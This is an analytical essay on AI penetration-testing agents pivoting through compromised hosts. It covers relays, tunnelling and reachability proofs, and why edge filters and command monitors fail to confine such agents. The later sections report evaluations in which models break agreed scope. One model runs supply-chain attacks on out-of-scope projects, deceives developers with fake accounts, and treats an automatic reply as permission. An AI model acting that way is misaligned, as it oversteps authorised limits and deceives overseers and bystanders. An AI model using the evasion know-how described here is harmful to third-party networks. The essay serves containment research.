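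Unlike SOCKS, a tunnel can carry the low-level messages that some network tools depend on, such as those that test whether a machine is switched on. Tunnelling means wrapping one protocol inside another. MITRE's *Protocol Tunneling* (2020) lists getting past network filters and reaching "otherwise unreachable systems" among tunnelling's uses. Its main example is SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login that can also carry other programs' connections. The simplest arrangement is a forwarded port, for which the agent fixes the destination in advance. Whatever a tool sends to a certain port on the platform travels through the encrypted connection to H3, which passes it on to that destination, such as the customer database.

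A fuller tunnel works like a VPN. The platform gets a virtual network card, and packets sent through it come out on the client's internal network. Each packet travels inside an outer packet addressed to H3. H3 unwraps the inner packet and forwards it, usually after replacing the source address with its own so that the reply returns to H3. Marques and colleagues report that pivoting is usually divided into "proxy" and "VPN" types, which they consider too coarse because some popular tools have features of both. The difference between the types matters to a defender estimating how much of the network an intruder can reach, but an address filter treats them alike because it reads only the outer header.

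Human intruders have used such tunnels for years. MITRE's list of cases now includes a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker instructed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to connect to victims through these tunnels.

H3 may also belong to a private network that extends beyond the client's premises. Companies often link their systems to those of suppliers through VPNs, or through mesh networks, in which every member can connect to the others over encrypted links. MITRE's *Connection Proxy* extends the idea of a proxy to trusted connections like these, within one organisation or across several. If the client shares a private network with its payment processor and H3 is a member, the agent doesn't have to break the VPN's encryption or build a tunnel, because H3 already has the keys and routes. One command to H3 can send a packet to the payment processor's network. If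 the agent instead copied the keys and tried to join from the platform, it would have to contact the VPN's gateway, and the edge filter would drop those packets unless the gateway was on the allowlist.

The agent can sometimes relay traffic through a machine it hasn't compromised, because many web applications fetch addresses on request. A chat program loads a preview of any posted link, and a translation site downloads whatever page a visitor submits. If H5 runs a helpdesk application with link previews, the agent can submit a link to a page on the client's internal network, and H5 will make the connection. That connection starts at H5, so it doesn't pass through the edge filter. Strictly speaking, this isn't pivoting. It is also clumsier, because the agent can't choose the kind of request and may get back only a title or a thumbnail. A support service can act as a relay in the same way.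 If the package mirror downloads from any address in a request, it is an open relay on the operator's own allowlist.

### The packets on either side of H3

The table compares the packet that reaches the operator's edge with the packet that H3 sends onward. The public addresses in the running example come from three blocks that *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) lists for examples, so they belong to no real machine. An unrelated company has the address 192.0.2.200. The payment processor's server has the address 192.168.40.7, from a range that IANA's official register, *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space*, lists for private use. H3 has a separate address on each network it belongs to.

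| What the agent does | Source and destination at the operator's edge | Source and destination on H3's far side |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the unrelated company directly | 198.51.100.10 → 192.0.2.200 (dropped) | No packet |
| Attacks H3 | 198.51.100.10 → 203.0.113.10 | No packet |
| Attacks H4 through H3 | 198.51.100.10 → 203.0.113.10 | 203.0.113.10 → 203.0.113.11 |
| Attacks the customer database through H3 | 198.51.100.10 → 203.0.113.10 | 10.20.0.3 → 10.20.0.25 |
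| Attacks the payment processor through H3 | 198.51.100.10 → 203.0.113.10 | 192.168.40.3 → 192.168.40.7 |
| Attacks the unrelated company through H3 | 198.51.100.10 → 203.0.113.10 | 203.0.113.10 → 192.0.2.200 |

The edge filter receives the same approved pair of addresses in every row except the direct attack on the unrelated company. Its log would therefore show identical addresses for the attack on H4, the database, the payment processor and, when attacked indirectly, the unrelated company. Of these, the contract allows only the attack on H4.

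As a relay, H3 receives data from one connection and sends it out on another, with a new header. A router would instead forward the packet with its destination address intact (address translation aside), so a filter anywhere along the route could read where the packet was going. The database replies to H3, because H3's address was the source. H3 then sends the contents to the platform in a new packet, which the edge filter lets in as part of a connection it has already approved.

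The narrow guarantee holds in every row, since it covers only the packets that leave the platform.

Pivoting can also reach machines with no route to the internet, such as the customer database at 10.20.0.25, because H3 is connected to both networks. According to MITRE, the North Korean hacking group Lazarus similarly used a compromised router as a proxy between a victim's corporate network and a restricted part of it.

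The allowlist still hinders the agent, which has to break into one of eight machines or find a service on the list that will fetch addresses for it before it can reach anyone else. If all eight are well defended and the support services are strict, the agent has nothing to pivot through. H3 can also reach only what its own network allows, so a client firewall that stops web servers from opening connections to the internet would prevent the attack on the unrelated company. But the client controls that firewall, and the operator may not know whether it blocks those connections. MITRE's *Proxy* also notes that attackers can chain several proxies together, so the agent may be able to reach machines that H3 can't.

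### Inspecting the contents

If a SOCKS connection is unencrypted, a firewall that inspects content as well as headers can read the final destination, which is at a known place in the request. The firewall can then compare that destination with the allowlist and cut the connection if it doesn't match.

Encryption hides the destination from anyone inspecting the traffic. The SOCKS standard requires the client to encrypt its request, including the destination field, whenever the method it negotiated with the server provides confidentiality. SSH tunnels encrypt all their contents. Marques and colleagues cite encryption as one of the main reasons researchers who look for pivoting have turned from packet contents to traffic patterns.

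The operator can impose a decrypting proxy on its own platform, but the proxy recovers only part of this. The agent can run software on both the platform and H3, so it can encrypt a message with its own key before the ordinary web encryption applies. Removing the outer layer would leave data the proxy cannot read. Refusing all unreadable data would block much legitimate testing, since exploits and file transfers often consist of data an inspector cannot interpret. It would also do little against messages that pass for ordinary text.

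Perfect decryption would not solve the problem either, because an order need not contain an address. Suppose the agent tells H3, in plain English, to survey nearby machines. H3 can derive their addresses from its own network settings and contact each one. A filter that searches the order for forbidden destinations finds none. The results will probably contain addresses, so an inspector could recognise the breach when they come back, but only after H3 has contacted the machines.

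An uploaded program separates the order further from its effects. It can select targets by rules that make sense only on H3, such as trying every machine that H3 has recently exchanged data with. It can also delay its start, so a program uploaded at noon and set to start at midnight will run even if the operator has switched off the platform by then.

A monitor that judges what commands mean, such as the second model in *ScopeJudge*, could flag a command to look for neighbouring machines. Such a monitor would probably stop many careless breaches. But it would have to predict what a program will do on someone else's machine, in a network that the operator may know little about. Its judgements can also be wrong, so it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that makes an address filter attractive.

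### Cutting the control channel

The operator could instead remove H3 from the allowlist as soon as the agent takes it over. The agent could then no longer directly send H3 new commands or collect results from it.

This rule is reasonable for some tests. A client who only wants to know which of its eight hosts an attacker could break into loses little if work on each host stops at proof of access. But the rule would also prevent most of what an intrusion agent does after that point, including work the client authorised. The agent could not check which files on H3 an intruder could read, or whether H3 gives an intruder a way into H4. An evaluator measuring how well an agent conducts a long intrusion would have to stop at the first success.

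The rule is also hard to apply because the filter can't directly detect that the agent has compromised H3. The attack on H3 and the commands that follow can go to the same address and port. Something else, perhaps the agent's own report or a monitor on the platform, would have to trigger the rule. The operator would also have to delete the existing entry in the state table. Even then, a program already running on H3 would continue.

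Blocking only some traffic to H3 preserves more of the test but is less effective. An operator might allow web traffic but refuse remote logins, assuming that a control channel needs them. MITRE's examples of tunnelling include tools that carry remote desktop, file-sharing and SSH connections inside web requests, and others that carry control traffic inside name lookups. Limiting the name server to names in scope closes the lookup route, but the web route stays open as long as the agent is allowed to test H3's website.

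H3 can also open the control channel itself. Attackers often set it up this way because a firewall may block most incoming connections to a server but still let the server connect out. The first packet reaches the operator's edge with H3's address as its source and the platform's as its destination, the reverse of the approved pair. Once the filter accepts the connection, the platform can send commands to H3 as replies. Lin and colleagues left their platform's inbound ports open to receive such connections.

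Refusing every incoming connection would prevent this version, but the agent could still connect out to H3 if H3 accepts connections. Accepting incoming connections only from allowlisted addresses doesn't help, because H3 is on the list. The agent can pivot through H3 over any connection that lets it control H3, whichever machine opened the connection.

### A relay on the operator's side

A relay doesn't always hide the final destination from the edge filter. Suppose the operator places a SOCKS server inside its own network, between the platform and the edge, and a tool on the platform uses it to connect to 192.0.2.200. The server's onward connection has to cross the edge. The packet arrives there with the server's address as its source, but its destination is still 192.0.2.200, so the filter drops it.

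This is close to what Leech and colleagues had in mind, and the idea predates their standard. *Firewall Gateways* (1994), a chapter of an early book on internet security, describes a firewall as combining filters, which block certain traffic, with a gateway, which provides relay services to make up for what the filters block. A relay in that position can do more than an address filter, such as requiring each tool to identify itself and accepting or refusing destinations by name.

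The operator can even force every tool to use this relay by making it the platform's only way out. But the agent is allowed to connect to H3, so the relay will make that connection. Once the agent can run programs on H3, those programs use H3's own network connections. Their traffic doesn't have to go back through the operator's network first, and nothing at the operator's edge can force it to. The relay would log a permitted connection to H3, just as the filter did.

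Whether the agent can send traffic from H3 depends on how much control it has over H3. If the flaw it found lets it read files on H3 but not run programs or make H3 fetch addresses, it can't start a connection from there. It can read a database password from one of H3's files, but using the password would mean contacting the database from the platform, where the filter would drop the packet.

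## Which machines remain reachable when victims act as relays

The narrow guarantee holds even while the agent attacks an unrelated company through H3, so most operators will want a wider one. Under the wider guarantee, neither the platform nor any machine acting for the agent ever contacts a machine outside the permitted set. That set consists of the authorised targets and the support services in their ordinary use.

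Whether an allowlist achieves this depends on the networks behind the allowed machines.

### Building the reachable set

Each machine is a point in a graph. An arrow runs from machine u to machine v if control of u would let the agent open a connection from u to v, or send v packets unprompted. Arrows have a direction because a firewall may let H3 connect to the customer database but stop the database from connecting to H3.

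A machine counts as compromisable if the agent could take it over once the agent can contact it. A machine that makes connections on request also counts, even if the agent never controls it, but its arrows lead only to the addresses it will contact that way. H5's link previews are an example.

The reachable set is every machine the agent can contact, directly or through any chain of relays. To build it, start with the allowlist. For each compromisable machine already in the set, add every machine that its arrows point to, and repeat until a round adds nothing. In symbols, if A is the allowlist and Rₖ is the set after k rounds:

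R₀ = A

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : some compromisable u in Rₖ has an arrow to v}

The process must end because there are finitely many machines and every round except the last adds at least one. A machine that the agent can contact but can't use as a relay joins the set of reachable machines but doesn't make any others reachable.

### When the wider guarantee holds

Assume that the edge filter works and that the agent may try anything, so that it takes over every compromisable machine it can contact. The wider guarantee then holds exactly when both of these conditions are true:

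1. Every machine on the allowlist is in the permitted set.
2. No compromisable machine in the reachable set has an arrow to a machine outside the permitted set.

To prove that the conditions are sufficient, suppose both hold but the agent still contacts a machine outside the permitted set, and let v be the first such machine. The platform can't have contacted v directly, because the filter passes traffic only to the allowlist, which is inside the permitted set by condition 1. So some other machine, u, contacted v on the agent's behalf. The agent must have reached u through a chain of contacts that began at the allowlist, so u is in the reachable set. Since u is also compromisable and has an arrow to v, this contradicts condition 2.

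Both conditions are necessary. If condition 1 is false, the agent can directly contact an allowlisted machine outside the permitted set. If condition 2 is false, some compromisable machine u in the reachable set has an arrow to a machine v outside the permitted set. Since a chain of compromisable machines leads from the allowlist to u, the agent can take over each machine in turn, including u, and then contact v.

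Together, the two conditions amount to requiring that every reachable machine be permitted. To check the guarantee, the operator needs to examine only the permitted machines and the arrows that leave them. A single arrow to a supplier's network breaks the guarantee, so the operator needs a map of that network only to find out how far the agent could go.

The proof assumes that the allowlist covers the platform's only way out. If there is a second one, the operator has to add every machine it leads to to the allowlisted machines before building the reachable set.

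The necessity half also assumes that the agent keeps any access it gains. If the client restarts H3 and this removes the agent, the agent may contact fewer machines than the reachable set contains, but never more.

The guarantee covers contact and nothing else, so it would not rule out an attack on the package mirror.

### Sixty-five machines behind one host

Suppose the client in the running example has disconnected seven of its eight hosts from the internal network, so that only H3 can still open connections to the forty machines there. The client's firewall stops all eight hosts from opening connections to the internet. One internal machine, in the purchasing department, also has a private link to 25 machines at a supplier. Assume that the agent can compromise any machine it can reach, except the two support services.

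The allowlist contains the eight hosts, the name server and the package mirror. All ten are authorised, so the platform cannot contact any unauthorised machine directly. The first round adds the 40 internal machines through H3, the second adds the supplier's 25 machines through the purchasing computer, and the third adds none. In total, 75 machines are reachable, of which 65 are unauthorised.

The table shows the effect of several changes, each made on its own. In every row, the platform can contact no unauthorised machines directly.

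| Change | Unauthorised machines in the reachable set |
|---|---|
| No change | 65 |
| The supplier closes its link | 40 |
| The client authorises attacks on its forty internal machines | 25 |
| The client lets H3 contact only the customer database | 65 |
| The operator takes H3 off the allowlist | 65 |
| The client removes H3's route to the internal network | 0 |

Removing H3's route into the internal network would stop the agent from reaching any unauthorised machine, because every path to one uses that route. But H3's website may need the customer database, so the client may not be able to remove the route. Restricting H3 to the database cuts its arrows into the internal network from forty to one. The reachable set stays the same if the agent can take over the database and the database can connect to the other internal machines. However, the agent must then break into the database first,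 which may be hard.

Another reason taking H3 off the allowlist fails is that the agent can take over H4, which is still on the list, and contact H3 from there. To prevent this, the operator would have to remove all eight hosts from the list, or the client would have to stop them from connecting to H3.

A wider scope helps only as far as the client's authority extends. If the scope covers everything that the targets can contact, an agent can pivot freely without leaving the permitted set. But the client in the example has the right to authorise attacks only on its own forty machines, not on the supplier's.

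### Several ways out

An exit is a permitted machine with an arrow to a machine outside the permitted set. The example has one exit, H3, and assumes that the agent will take it over. A particular agent will take over some machines and fail at others, so an operator may prefer to use probabilities of takeover.

Suppose there are three exits, and the agent has a 0.3 chance of compromising each, independently of the others. It fails at all three with probability 0.7³, so the chance that it compromises at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The 0.3 is an illustration, but moderate risks add up quickly. If all eight hosts were exits, as in the original example, the chance would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. To keep the total risk from three exits below 5%, the client would have to get the chance for each one below about 1.7%.

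Independence is a strong assumption. If all three exits run the same web software and the agent can compromise them only through a flaw in it, it will compromise either all of them or none, and the chance that it compromises at least one is just 0.3. If it never compromises two in the same run, the chance is 0.9. The probability of getting out therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.9, even if the operator knows the exact risk for each machine.

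### Lampson's confinement problem

The same difficulty arises inside a single computer. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer wants to confine the program, that is, to stop it from passing the data to anyone else, including the program's owner.

Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He considered this quite impractical because programs need services from the operating system. He therefore proposed a rule he named transitivity, which requires that any program a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. Trusting a program meant believing that it would neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it.

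The attack platform corresponds to the confined program, and H3 to a program that it calls. H3 does not count as trusted in Lampson's sense, because the agent's task is to take it over. His rule therefore requires confining H3 as well, and also the database if H3 may contact it. An edge filter confines only the platform. Condition 2 is essentially the transitivity rule for machines. It requires every machine that the agent can reach either to resist takeover or to have no way out of the permitted set.

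Lampson took on a harder problem than stopping connections, because information can also escape indirectly. A confined program could vary how heavily it used the computer, and a program running alongside could measure the slowdown and decode a message. Such a signal can carry secrets to an accomplice who is watching for it, but it can't break into a stranger's machine. An operator can mostly ignore these signals when the goal is to protect strangers, but has to deal with them after promising that the client's data will not leak.

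### Finding the arrows

Calculating the reachable set requires knowing which machines can connect directly to which others. A related question in network engineering is which packets a network will carry from one point to another. *On Static Reachability Analysis of IP Networks* (Xie, Greenberg and colleagues, 2005) showed how to answer it from the routers' configuration files, without sending any test traffic.

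They label each link between routers with the set of packets it lets through. A packet can travel along a path only if every link accepts it, so they intersect the sets along each path. A packet can get from one point to another if at least one path accepts it, so they then take the union over all paths. The result is an upper bound, the largest set of packets the network could ever deliver between the two points. They also express the effects of routing as packet filters, which lets them treat routes and firewall rules together.

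An operator needs an upper bound here, because an arrow that exists only some of the time still breaks the guarantee. Xie and colleagues describe a company that plans to add two backup links between its offices. The new links would let some multicast traffic (packets addressed to many machines at once) leave one office even though a filter on that office's usual link blocks it. The backup links carry nothing under normal conditions, so test packets would not reveal the mistake unless somebody shut down a main link first. An operator who checks for onward routes from H3 by sending a few packets at one time could likewise miss a route that exists only under other conditions.

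This method gives the arrows but not the reachable set, because Xie and colleagues did not model compromised hosts. In the example, it would show that packets can travel from H3 to the database and from the purchasing computer to the supplier, but not that an agent could combine the two routes by taking over the machines in between.

The arrows may also be wrong, because the configuration files are a snapshot and a technician may change a rule the next day. Xie and colleagues designed their analysis for a network under one organisation's control, so the client's files would reveal little about what lies beyond the supplier's link. They could not directly model a firewall that keeps a state table, so they suggested calculating reachability twice, once assuming an earlier packet has opened the way and once assuming none has. A cautious operator would use the result with more arrows. Even perfect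 files can mislead. Mai, Khurshid and colleagues point out in *Debugging the Data Plane with Anteater* that analysing a configuration can't reveal bugs in the router's software, so they analyse the data plane, the part of the network that forwards packets.

Sometimes no machine in the permitted set can reach a machine outside it, as in a properly closed cyber range. There, the allowlist and the range's isolation together prevent the agent from reaching outside machines, even through a victim. Live company networks are less likely to be closed in this way. Xie and colleagues cite a survey in which only 10 of 27 enterprise networks had packet filters on their internal links. The survey is more than twenty years old, and some of the networks restricted traffic by withholding routes instead, so it isn't a good estimate of present practice. It does suggest that an operator should not assume a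 client has divided its network internally.

### Deciding which machines can fall

The other input is the list of machines that can be compromised. Researchers who study attack graphs, diagrams of how an intruder can combine weaknesses in a network, have worked on identifying these machines since at least the 1990s.

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) represents a network as a list of facts, such as which machines can connect to each other and what rights the attacker has on each. An exploit requires some facts to be true and makes others true. The paper's program starts with the initial facts, marks every fact that one exploit could add, then every fact that a second could add, and so on until a round adds nothing. A simpler version of this procedure, which leaves out the details of each exploit, finds the set of reachable machines.

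Ammann and colleagues assume that an attacker never has to backtrack, because no exploit undoes what an earlier one achieved. This makes the calculation far smaller. For a problem with only five hosts and eight exploits, an earlier method took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows. Their method needs at most 229 points for the same problem. The assumption isn't strictly true. For instance, relaying traffic through a machine occupies a port there, so the attacker can't use that port for a second relay at the same time. They reply that a clever attacker can switch back and forth between the two relays.

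Their worked example also shows the limits of monitoring traffic only at the network edge. An attacker outside a firewall wants full control of the second of two hosts behind it. A detection system watches traffic that crosses the firewall and raises an alarm at certain remote logins. Ammann and colleagues find three chains of exploits that succeed. The system detects two of them because they include such a login from outside. In the third, the attacker takes over the first host without such a login, then logs in from there to the second. The system misses this login because it never crosses the firewall.

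*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) expresses the same reasoning as logical rules that a program applies repeatedly. Under one rule, an attacker who can contact a service with a suitable flaw gains control of its machine with that service's rights. Under another, an attacker who controls one machine can contact any other machine that the network lets it connect to. The program took about 16 seconds to analyse an artificial network of 2,000 machines, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle for most penetration tests.

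The flaws on each machine are harder to establish. Ou and colleagues use a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities, but an intrusion agent may discover an unpublished one. They therefore let an administrator add hypothetical flaws and check whether the network would still be secure if one or two were discovered. With 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, testing each hypothetical flaw individually took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds.

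Predictions based only on known flaws can fail badly. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, tested MulVAL on 199 target machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations. Two teams of Swedish defence specialists attacked them for two days with publicly available tools. The teams gained full control of 40 machines:

| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Machines that fell |
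|---|---|---|
| Attackers can gain full control | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Attackers cannot gain full control | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The machines that MulVAL rated as safe were compromised more than three times as often as the others. In all 34 of these compromises, the attackers used a flaw that the vulnerability scanner had missed. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted only seven of the 34. It wrongly treated the flaws in the other 27 as giving an attacker only limited rights. Once they corrected that too, it predicted all 40 successful attacks.

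The errors came from the information about flaws, and the authors found little reason to doubt the logic that chains the flaws together. An operator who wants a guarantee should therefore not rely on a scanner's report that H3 is safe. It is more cautious to assume that the agent can compromise every machine it can contact, so that the reachable set depends only on the arrows.

That choice will overstate what most agents achieve. The teams took over 6 of the 80 machines that MulVAL rated as open to them, and 40 of 199 overall, on networks that the organisers had deliberately left outdated. They might have taken others with more time, so a failure within two days doesn't prove that a machine is secure. An unskilled agent may never get past H3, and then the allowlist and the agent's own limits together keep strangers safe. But the operator loses that protection when it switches to a better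 model, even if the allowlist and network stay the same. Experiments are needed to measure how well current agents pivot.

### Damage that strangers download

So far, every arrow has stood for a connection that a victim opens. An agent can also harm machines that its victims never connect to. If H3's website offers an installer for the client's ordering software, the agent can replace it with a malicious version, and the client's customers may download and run it. Because each customer's computer opens the connection, a firewall that stops H3 from opening connections will still let the file through.

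Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with a similar case, in which a program stores data until its owner calls the program and collects the data. The Python package that Claude published also spread this way.

In an example attack described by Ou and colleagues, an intruder takes over a web server, then a file server that the web server is allowed to contact. The intruder alters programs on the file server that people at other computers use. When somebody runs an altered program, the intruder gains access to that person's computer. They found that moving the web pages onto the web server and blocking connections from its part of the network to the internal part removed the damage to users' computers from the analysis.

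The diagram can include these effects with a second kind of arrow, from u to v if v fetches something from u and acts on it. The proof still works with both kinds of arrow, as long as strangers can't fetch anything from the platform itself. This is discouraging for tests on live websites, because almost any public web server has arrows of the second kind to its visitors, and nobody can list the visitors in advance. In the example, removing H3's route to the internal network reduces the number of unauthorised machines the agent can contact to 0, but the number it can harm is unknown. To make that 0 too, somebody would have to prevent the agent from changing what visitors receive, or give it a copy of the site that has no real visitors.

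NotPetya, malware released in June 2017, showed how far damage can spread by these two routes. It encrypted the hard drives of the computers it infected. *NotPetya (2017)*, in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, describes how the malware arrived through a central update to M.E.Doc, a tax accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. According to a magazine account republished by the security company ISSP, Russian military hackers had taken over the update servers that spring, which gave them a hidden way into thousands of computers in Ukraine and abroad that had the program installed.

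The malware then spread automatically from machine to machine. Fortune's *Petya-Infected Computers Can Spread Ransomware Simply by Sharing Networks* (2017) reported a warning from the Ukrainian software firm that hackers had compromised every computer sharing a network with its infected software. A computer that had never run M.E.Doc could therefore be compromised through a private network connection to one that had. About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, but the victims also included multinational companies such as Maersk, Merck and FedEx. The White House put the damage at billions of dollars and called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate".

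A filter at the edge of the attackers' own network would have had no effect on NotPetya's spread once the M.E.Doc update was out. The computers that installed the update fetched it from M.E.Doc's servers, and later infections passed between machines on the victims' own networks. NotPetya was not a test of such a filter, however, because the attackers were not trying to stay within an agreed scope and the malware spread by itself instead of waiting for an agent's orders.

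## Evidence that AI agents work through compromised machines and permitted services

The reachable set is everything an agent could reach if it took over every machine it could contact. A real agent may lack the skill to do this, or may have the skill and still keep to its instructions. This raises three questions: can agents work through compromised machines, do they leave the agreed scope when their goal requires it, and has either happened outside a test?

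### Practice networks that require several hops

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 hosts and tested whether language models could break into them without human help. The goal was to steal certain files in ten of the networks and to gain full control of certain hosts in the other thirty. The attacks run through several "stepping stone" hosts.

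Existing systems mostly failed when the researchers first tried several of them on ten of the networks. The best, a plain command line with a prompt that an expert had helped to write, stole some of the data in two networks. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of what it attempted was irrelevant to the goal. When it took over a machine, it often sent each new command by running the exploit again, which is unreliable, and that unreliability compounds along a chain. If each of four links works 80% of the time (an illustrative figure), the whole chain works 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time.

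In Incalmo, the researchers' own system, the language model only chooses high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs carry them out. One of these programs is a command server that tracks the compromised machines and handles any relaying. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo captured at least one of the chosen files or hosts in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 for the same model using the expert's prompt. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

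One of the networks imitates the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau. Incalmo took over a web server, found no way further into the network from it, and took over another. There it found login details in plain text, which it used to take over the databases behind that server. It then copied the data to a web server and downloaded it from there. In the running example, that web server would be H3, and the stolen data would cross the operator's edge only as a download from a permitted host.

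A 2025 model could plan a pivot, but it needed conventional software to carry one out. Language models did badly when Singer and colleagues had them execute the plans as well. The size of the planning model mattered less, since Incalmo succeeded in most of the networks even with the small Claude Haiku 3.5. An agent that has never got past H3 might therefore do so with better tools and the same model.

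Nobody defended the networks in the experiment, which made the attacker's task easier. The experiment also covered only known vulnerabilities. The figure of 37 is the number of networks that Incalmo beat at least once, not a success rate per attempt.

### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's April results, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Scores on Zero Energy, the hardened range with the misconfigured router, came later in the year.

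| Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 (unconfirmed) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The May figure comes from Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, which marks it as pending confirmation from AISI's own publication.

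In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. These totals don't show how often the models pivoted, because a step needs a pivot only if the agent's starting machine can't contact the step's target. For example, logging in to a server that accepts connections only from other internal machines requires a pivot, but cracking a stolen password doesn't. A model that ends with control of the whole network has very probably pivoted at least once.

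Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones. It has strong security controls and no route planted by its designers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Astra scores in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The models also built or repaired some of their own tools, as Help Net Security notes, so they depended less on the ready-made software that Incalmo supplied. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

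The perfect scores on Zero Energy are strong evidence that these models can break into hardened machines, but weaker evidence that they can relay traffic through them, because the router fault let the models skip the outward-facing hosts, where the first pivot should have taken place. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", according to Mathur, and plans to test both an outside and an inside start in the next version.

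AISI also disabled internet access in every Zero Energy run, so even a model that was good at pivoting could reach only machines on the range. The results are evidence of skill, but they can't establish whether a model would have used a route out of the range if it had one.

### Thirty tasks with no permitted solution

To measure that inclination, Caldwell and colleagues hid a piece of text, called a flag, behind the boundary in each of ScopeBench's 30 tasks. One version of each task measures the agent's capability by allowing it to do anything. The other states a scope, with prohibitions such as "do not pivot to any internal system". The agent can't recover the flag without breaking that scope, so submitting it shows that the agent broke the rules.

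Eight models attempted each unrestricted task three times and each scoped task six times, for a total of 2,160 runs. The agent submitted the flag in 227 of the 1,440 scoped runs. Because an agent can also go out of scope without finding the flag, or find it and not submit it, a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the remaining scoped runs and marked 331 more as violations. In 46 of these, the agent had recovered the flag but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognise that they had gone out of scope, then spend the rest of the run searching for a permitted solution that didn't exist.

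| Model | Solved without a scope | Submitted the flag despite the scope | Kept to the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 55.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 60.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 86.7% |
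| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 75.6% |

Opus 4.8 is more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and kept to the scope about twice as often, so more capable models don't necessarily exceed the scope more often. Trinity kept to the scope most often, but its high score in the last column can mislead, because it solved only about one task in eight even with no restrictions.

The judge's only errors in the audit were false positives. An expert who did not know the judge's verdicts examined 100 of the runs in which the agent had submitted no flag. The judge had caught all 36 violations that the expert found, but it had also reported violations in 14 runs that had none. After weighting the sample to match the full set, Caldwell and colleagues estimated that the judge wrongly reports violations in 9.5% of runs without any.

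That is enough to correct the scores. The judge flagged 22.7% of the Opus 4.8 runs that submitted no flag. If v is the true share of violations among those runs, then:

0.227 = v + 0.095 × (1 − v)

This gives v ≈ 0.146. The 9.4% of runs that submitted the flag also count as violations, so the total violation rate is 0.094 + 0.906 × 0.146, or about 22.6%. The correction raises the share of runs in which Opus 4.8 kept to the scope from 70.0% to 77.4%, and raises Sonnet 4.6's share only from 34.4% to 38.1%. False alarms therefore don't explain the gap between the two models, although a single expert may share some of the judge's biases.

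All these rates come from tasks that force the agent to choose between failing and cheating, so Caldwell and colleagues regard them as an upper bound on the rates to expect when a permitted route to the goal exists. The tasks also look like hacking games, and the researchers suspect that an agent that noticed this might behave more cautiously or more recklessly. Averaged over the eight models, violation rates were within half a percentage point of each other whether the instructions came as a formal brief with numbered rules of engagement or as a casual message.

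ScopeBench provides less evidence about pivoting specifically. Two of its 30 tasks involve moving from one host to another, and two more involve a server that can fetch pages or previews for the agent, like H5 in the running example. The published scores pool all 30 tasks. Many of the other tasks forbid actions on a host that the agent may contact, such as reassigning a helpdesk ticket or reading another customer's records. An edge filter wouldn't prevent those violations, and the agent wouldn't need a relay to commit them.

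### GPT-6 Astra and other people's software

ScopeBench's eight models don't include GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before release for a different kind of breach. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install, as Mythos 5 tried to do on GitHub.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results of an AISI security test, run in a simulation with an imitation internet and software projects outside the test's scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on these out-of-scope projects in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI's own summary also concludes that Astra does this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

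AISI then reworded the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to certain local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An operator who relies on an agent to ask before crossing a boundary therefore needs a person who can refuse the request.

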